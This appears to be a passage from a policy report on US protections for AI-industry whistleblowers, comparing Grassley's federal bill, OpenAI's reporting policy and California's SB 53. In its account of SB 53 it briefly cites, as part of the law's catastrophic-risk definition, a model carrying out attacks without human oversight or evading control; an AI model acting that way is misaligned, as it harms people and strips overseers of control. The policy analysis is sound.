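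If a departing employee signed a non-disparagement agreement to keep her equity, the bill's ban on waivers would protect her later reports to officials. It would not cancel her promise not to criticise the company in public, because the bill creates no right to public criticism. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in 2024, but under this bill another AI company could still make departing staff choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company.

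### What the bill leaves out

The bill offers whistleblowers no reward. Luskin explains that Congress usually creates awards only when it passes broad standards for an industry, and it has not done so for AI. A worker whose report also concerns securities fraud might still qualify for an SEC award. The bill names no office with AI expertise to receive reports, so it does not provide the clear point of contact that Saunders had asked for. Mitchell had suggested that companies open an internal channel and explain the law to their staff, but the bill would require neither. Bullock and Arnold consider the lack of such duties a strength, because an employer can comply simply by not retaliating.

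Gitau and colleagues list several further omissions. A company that retaliates would have to compensate the worker but would not be fined, so Gitau and colleagues propose penalties of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue. The bill protects reports of breaches of federal law but not of state law, although states have passed most of the new rules on AI. It does not protect a worker who refuses an unlawful order. It also has no provision on visas, so an employee whose right to live in the United States depends on her employer could lose that right as well as her job.

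The bill's protection for any "lawful act" could also leave out some workers who reveal trade secrets. The immunity in federal trade-secret law covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so it may not cover a worker who reveals secrets to report a danger that breaks no law. Her employer could then argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the bill does not protect it. Adding a sentence that extends the immunity to these reports would remove the doubt.

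Sayidali and colleagues concentrate on three gaps. The first is that the bill helps people only after they have spoken, and does nothing about the deterrent effect of broad non-disclosure agreements, which the Government Accountability Office confirmed in a March 2026 report. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 applies even if the company never enforces such an agreement, and one 2024 case led to an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would apply to an exit agreement from the day the company wrote it. It might still allow a ban on public criticism if the agreement clearly permitted reports to the government.

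Their second gap concerns outsiders who test AI systems but aren't paid by the developer, such as academics and volunteer "red-teamers", who try to make a model misbehave. A developer that dislikes what they find can cut off their access. Paid staff at independent testing organisations are better protected than this suggests, because the bill does not require the AI violation to be the employer's own. A testing organisation could not dismiss an employee for telling a regulator about a developer's model, but the developer could still cut off the organisation's access.

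The third gap concerns equity, which gives a private company power over its staff because it controls when they can sell. Sayidali and colleagues would add one sentence stating that clawing back equity is retaliation. This would clearly help people who have made a report, but someone who had only refused to sign an exit agreement would also need the ban on silencing agreements.

### Progress in Congress

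Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025 that the bill seemed as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. It had support from both parties and little open opposition. But BillTrack50 lists no action on the House bill since the day it was introduced and referred to the Committee on Education and Workforce. There is also no sign of a committee vote on the Senate bill.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as Senate Amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, S. 4784. Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, so senators often try to attach measures that might never get a vote on their own. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance and praised it for extending protection to contractors, though the original bill already covers them.

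As of early December 2026, no public source appears to show that the Senate adopted amendment 6115 or that the final defence bill includes it. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate ordered other Grassley amendments to S. 4784 to "lie on the table", which leaves them outside the bill pending a vote that may never happen. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that business groups were still lobbying the Armed Services Committees of both chambers about the defence bill in October.

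Obernolte had meanwhile included whistleblower protections in a much larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. He and Lori Trahan, who had written to Altman with Warren in 2024, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Trahan's office said it would turn state rules on frontier safety into federal standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection. Sayidali and colleagues welcomed the draft's whistleblower clauses, though less warmly than Grassley's bill, and found the same three gaps in both.

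The sponsors seem to have left out the whistleblower clauses when they turned part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the act came from the larger draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dates the bill 23 July and lists the same six sponsors. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes nine sections, none of them about whistleblowers.

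Grassley's bill would still be more useful if Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer committed in its framework to three weeks of tests, the researcher whose managers allowed only four days could report a breach of federal law without having to prove a specific danger. The FRONTIER Act alone apparently would not protect her from retaliation for reporting it.

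Senate leaders were negotiating a separate AI safety bill in September. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) described a proposed duty of care and powers for government auditors. It mentioned no whistleblower clause, although Klobuchar was the leading Democrat in the talks. President Trump suggested he would not sign new AI rules.

On 9 October Trahan joined Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, and Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, in introducing a broader bill. According to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), it would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Those companies should include most AI developers, but "wrongdoing" may not cover a danger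 that breaks no law.

Any of these bills that Congress has not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

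## Whether employees need a law as well as company policies

By the time Grassley introduced his bill, OpenAI had dropped the exit terms that caused the scandal and published a policy protecting staff who raise concerns. If such policies work, a law would add little. The bill's supporters therefore have to show what a law can do for employees that company policies can't.

### The case for a statute

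The sponsors' fullest statements appear to date from 2025 and focus on what Congress does not know. Sen. Chris Coons said in a statement that he had long been concerned that tech companies know much more about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do. Sen. Chuck Grassley called whistleblowers one of the best ways to ensure that Congress keeps pace with the industry. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the National Employment Law Project, made a similar argument in a letter to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In a passage released by Grassley's office, they wrote that insiders, rather than regulators, "have consistently been among the first to warn" about the technologies they build.

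This argument would hold even if every company had an excellent internal policy. A company that receives a warning and fixes the problem has no reason to tell Congress, so legislators would not learn that other companies might have the same problem. A company policy could solve this only by letting staff go to Congress directly.

In remarks his office published in June 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley also objected to the contracts, saying that non-disclosure agreements stop people who know something is wrong from telling Congress. He called this a violation of free speech, which is doubtful as law because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. But a contract still deters an employee if it seems to forbid a report that her company's handbook permits. Grassley said that AI whistleblowers had already come to him, so the contracts do not deter everyone, but nobody knows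 how many others stayed quiet.

Outside groups have done more than the sponsors to explain why a company policy may fail to protect employees. The National Whistleblower Center's *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers* (2025) emphasizes the bill's remedies and access to jury trials, which company policies seldom match. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI workers, warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly do so and the employment contract does not disclaim them. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the at-will terms standard at US technology companies usually preserve management's full discretion. An employee dismissed in breach of a policy without enforceable rights might be able to complain only to the company that dismissed her.

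A company can also rewrite its promises. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute assessed nine developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative. However, these pledges were about safety, and OpenAI's promises to whistleblowers became more detailed over the same period.

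### What the companies promise

OpenAI's current policy is the best evidence for relying on company policies. It defines a safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, and OpenAI (2026) lists "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" as an example. The researcher whose managers cut three weeks of tests to four days could report the cut without showing a substantial and specific danger. Unlike Grassley's bill, the policy also forbids retaliation against someone who refuses to take part in misconduct. The policy covers contractors, and staff may report to regulators or Congress without telling OpenAI first.

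Employees can use OpenAI's Integrity Line anonymously. OpenAI writes that it cannot access the metadata that would identify them but can still exchange messages with them through the line. The compliance team may pass a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Companies can also act much faster than Congress. OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, five months after the Vox report, while Grassley's bill has apparently had no committee vote in more than eighteen months. AIWI sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations on the 2024 version and judged that the January 2026 revision at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations.

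Some evidence suggests that internal channels catch problems early. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may attract more reports, but it counts against the idea that internal channels exist only for show. Most whistleblowers also seem to want internal channels, since three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisation.

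However, reporting internally can be dangerous. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Among whistleblowers who won awards, 75% began internally. If the same were true of all whistleblowers, retaliation would be about six times as likely for those who reported internally first as for those who went straight to the authorities, but the real ratio could be quite different. There is probably still some difference, because a company cannot punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about.

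OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns is also weaker than its broad definition of them suggests. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns and says its review of them is not a formal investigation. The compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If the researcher's managers knew exactly how little testing four days allowed and went ahead anyway, the team could close her case without anyone independent judging the danger. AIWI found no right of appeal.

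Other developers have published less:

- **Anthropic** published a policy in December 2025 for reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an anonymous channel for such reports, an emergency alert system and a forum for suggesting improvements. AIWI noted that the company's policies on other misconduct were not public.
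- **Google DeepMind** had no public policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but Google's Code of Conduct offers reporting channels and forbids retaliation.
- **Meta** had not published its policy by January 2026, AIWI found. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of the policy as reasonable that July but wrote that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.
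- **xAI** told the institute that it had a policy and kept it private, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records.

A company can narrow what its whistleblowing policy covers without editing the policy. Anthropic's staff may report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but in 2026 Anthropic weakened that document's commitment to pause, so conduct that would previously have been a breach may no longer count as one.

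In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew suggested that the two companies' example could put pressure on the rest. But AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that an AI company he would not name had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to be released from their non-disclosure agreements. Grassley's bill would not release them, because it does not protect public disclosure.

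### A dismissal with two explanations

OpenAI says it dismissed its senior safety executive in January 2026 for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for the concerns she had raised in the preceding weeks. The timing fits both explanations, because a company might punish an objector within weeks but would also have to act on a genuine discrimination complaint whenever one arrived. An outsider would need to know who made the decision, when they first considered it, what they knew of her objections and how OpenAI had treated other people accused of similar conduct to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI holds most of that evidence and has legitimate reasons not to publish it, including the other employee's privacy.

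OpenAI's policy is not enough on its own. It forbids retaliation but does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, and OpenAI itself decides which of these took place. AIWI adds that the policy does not stop the company from claiming attorney-client privilege over its internal discussions of an employee's report.

A statute would let someone outside the company demand documents and question managers under oath, although it would not make the motive obvious either. Grassley's bill would shift much of the burden of proof to OpenAI. A hearing could also clear the company, which its own denial cannot do.

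Sayidali and colleagues argue that because retaliation is nearly impossible to prove, people still at OpenAI could be deterred from speaking up even if the company's account is true, since they have no way to check it. Koch (2026), one of the article's three authors, later argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that further dismissals at OpenAI exposed the risks of self-policing.

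### California requires a channel by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, combines the two approaches. Since January 2026, it has protected some reports by law and required the largest developers to run an internal reporting channel.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees but not contractors. Any employee may report a breach of the law itself, including a large developer's failure to follow the safety framework that the law requires it to publish. Employees may report a danger that breaks no law only if their job includes "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that wording might cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide.

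The danger must also arise from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Child-safety concerns like those the dismissed executive raised would normally fall outside this test.

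The researcher with four days for her biological weapons tests would be better protected. If her company's framework had promised three weeks, she could report a breach of the law. If it had promised nothing, she would need a safety role and reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and catastrophic. Even then, she should probably write to California's attorney general rather than her senator, because SB 53 protects such reports to a "federal authority", and the institute doubts that this includes members of Congress.

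| | OpenAI's policy | SB 53 | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Any good-faith concern about harm | Catastrophic risk, reported by staff in safety roles | Substantial and specific danger without an appropriate response |
| Contractors | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Who decides whether the company retaliated | OpenAI | State authorities or a court | The Labor Department or a court |

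Earlier drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final vote, narrowed the wording. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had raised concerns about the economic harm of protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. A spokesman for the bill's author, Scott Wiener, told the outlet that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups and academics. Harris had warned senators a year earlier about lobbyists making late requests for such changes, but the public record does not show who asked for which change. Grassley's bill has not yet gone through similar negotiations.

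The institute's reading of SB 53 shows that staff in safety roles may report a catastrophic danger before harm occurs, and that any employee may report that a developer is ignoring its own framework. The newspaper's comparison table therefore goes too far in listing the law as offering no protection before harm occurs.

The internal channel must accept anonymous reports. Developers must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the board, so directors don't have to rely on the chief executive to keep them informed. According to the institute, in January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be large enough for this duty to apply.

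OpenAI issued its revised policy the same month, with links to SB 53 and the attorney general's hotline. AIWI judged that the policy met the law's core requirements but found no mention of the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors or the yearly notice that tells staff of their rights. OpenAI may do all of these without writing them down. But it opened the anonymous line to everyone, although SB 53 guarantees access only to staff in safety roles. The law seems to have set a minimum without discouraging the company from going further.

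The policy's appendix on Europe is better evidence that law changes what companies promise. EU law protects some disclosures to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, and OpenAI acknowledges this for staff in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees. It also promises these staff that it will not reveal who made a report without that person's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The general policy, which applies to Americans, contains neither the acknowledgment nor the promise.

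An internal reporting channel is of little use if employees don't know about it or trust it. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders found that many did not know or understand their company's system, and some suspected that reporting would be ineffective or even a trap. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with requiring workplace notices of employees' rights. But the law's penalty for retaliation is weak, at no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of the law. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a lawsuit by the worker is a greater threat than that penalty. SB 53 also does not mention clawbacks of equity, so it does not settle the issue that began the dispute at OpenAI.

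### Objections from employers

No organised campaign against the federal bill appears to be on record, but employers' groups did object to SB 53, a California bill. A State Assembly analysis listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless amended. These groups were responding to the whole bill, and may have objected more to its transparency rules than to its whistleblower protections.

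The most substantial worry is about trade secrets. Transformer describes executives' fear that staff could release secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and Gandhi said that more people could abuse such protection if too many are eligible. Grassley answers that his bill would not end "companies' rights to confidentiality". It protects reports to officials and within the company, so it would not protect an engineer who sent model weights to a competitor. OpenAI already accepts much of this principle, writing in the announcement of its revised policy that its ban on revealing trade secrets is subject to the right to make protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). Some risk remains, because a company cannot control what a member of Congress does with a secret.

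Employers could also object that the bill reaches almost any business that uses AI, including a bank with automated lending software. A wider law means more disputes, and an employer could face legal fees and a jury trial even in a case it wins. But the bill does not require the bank to set up a hotline or file reports, and it costs an employer nothing until a worker alleges retaliation. California's narrower wording leaves companies and employees unsure who is eligible for protection.

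Federal protection would overlap with state law. New York already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes the state attorney general's invitation to AI workers to use a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. But most states protect only reports of illegality, so two engineers at the same company could have different rights if one works in New York and the other in Texas. State rules also may not last, since President Trump directed the US attorney general in December 2025 to sue to overturn state AI regulations. A federal statute would give both engineers the same minimum protection and would remain in force if a court struck down a state's AI law.
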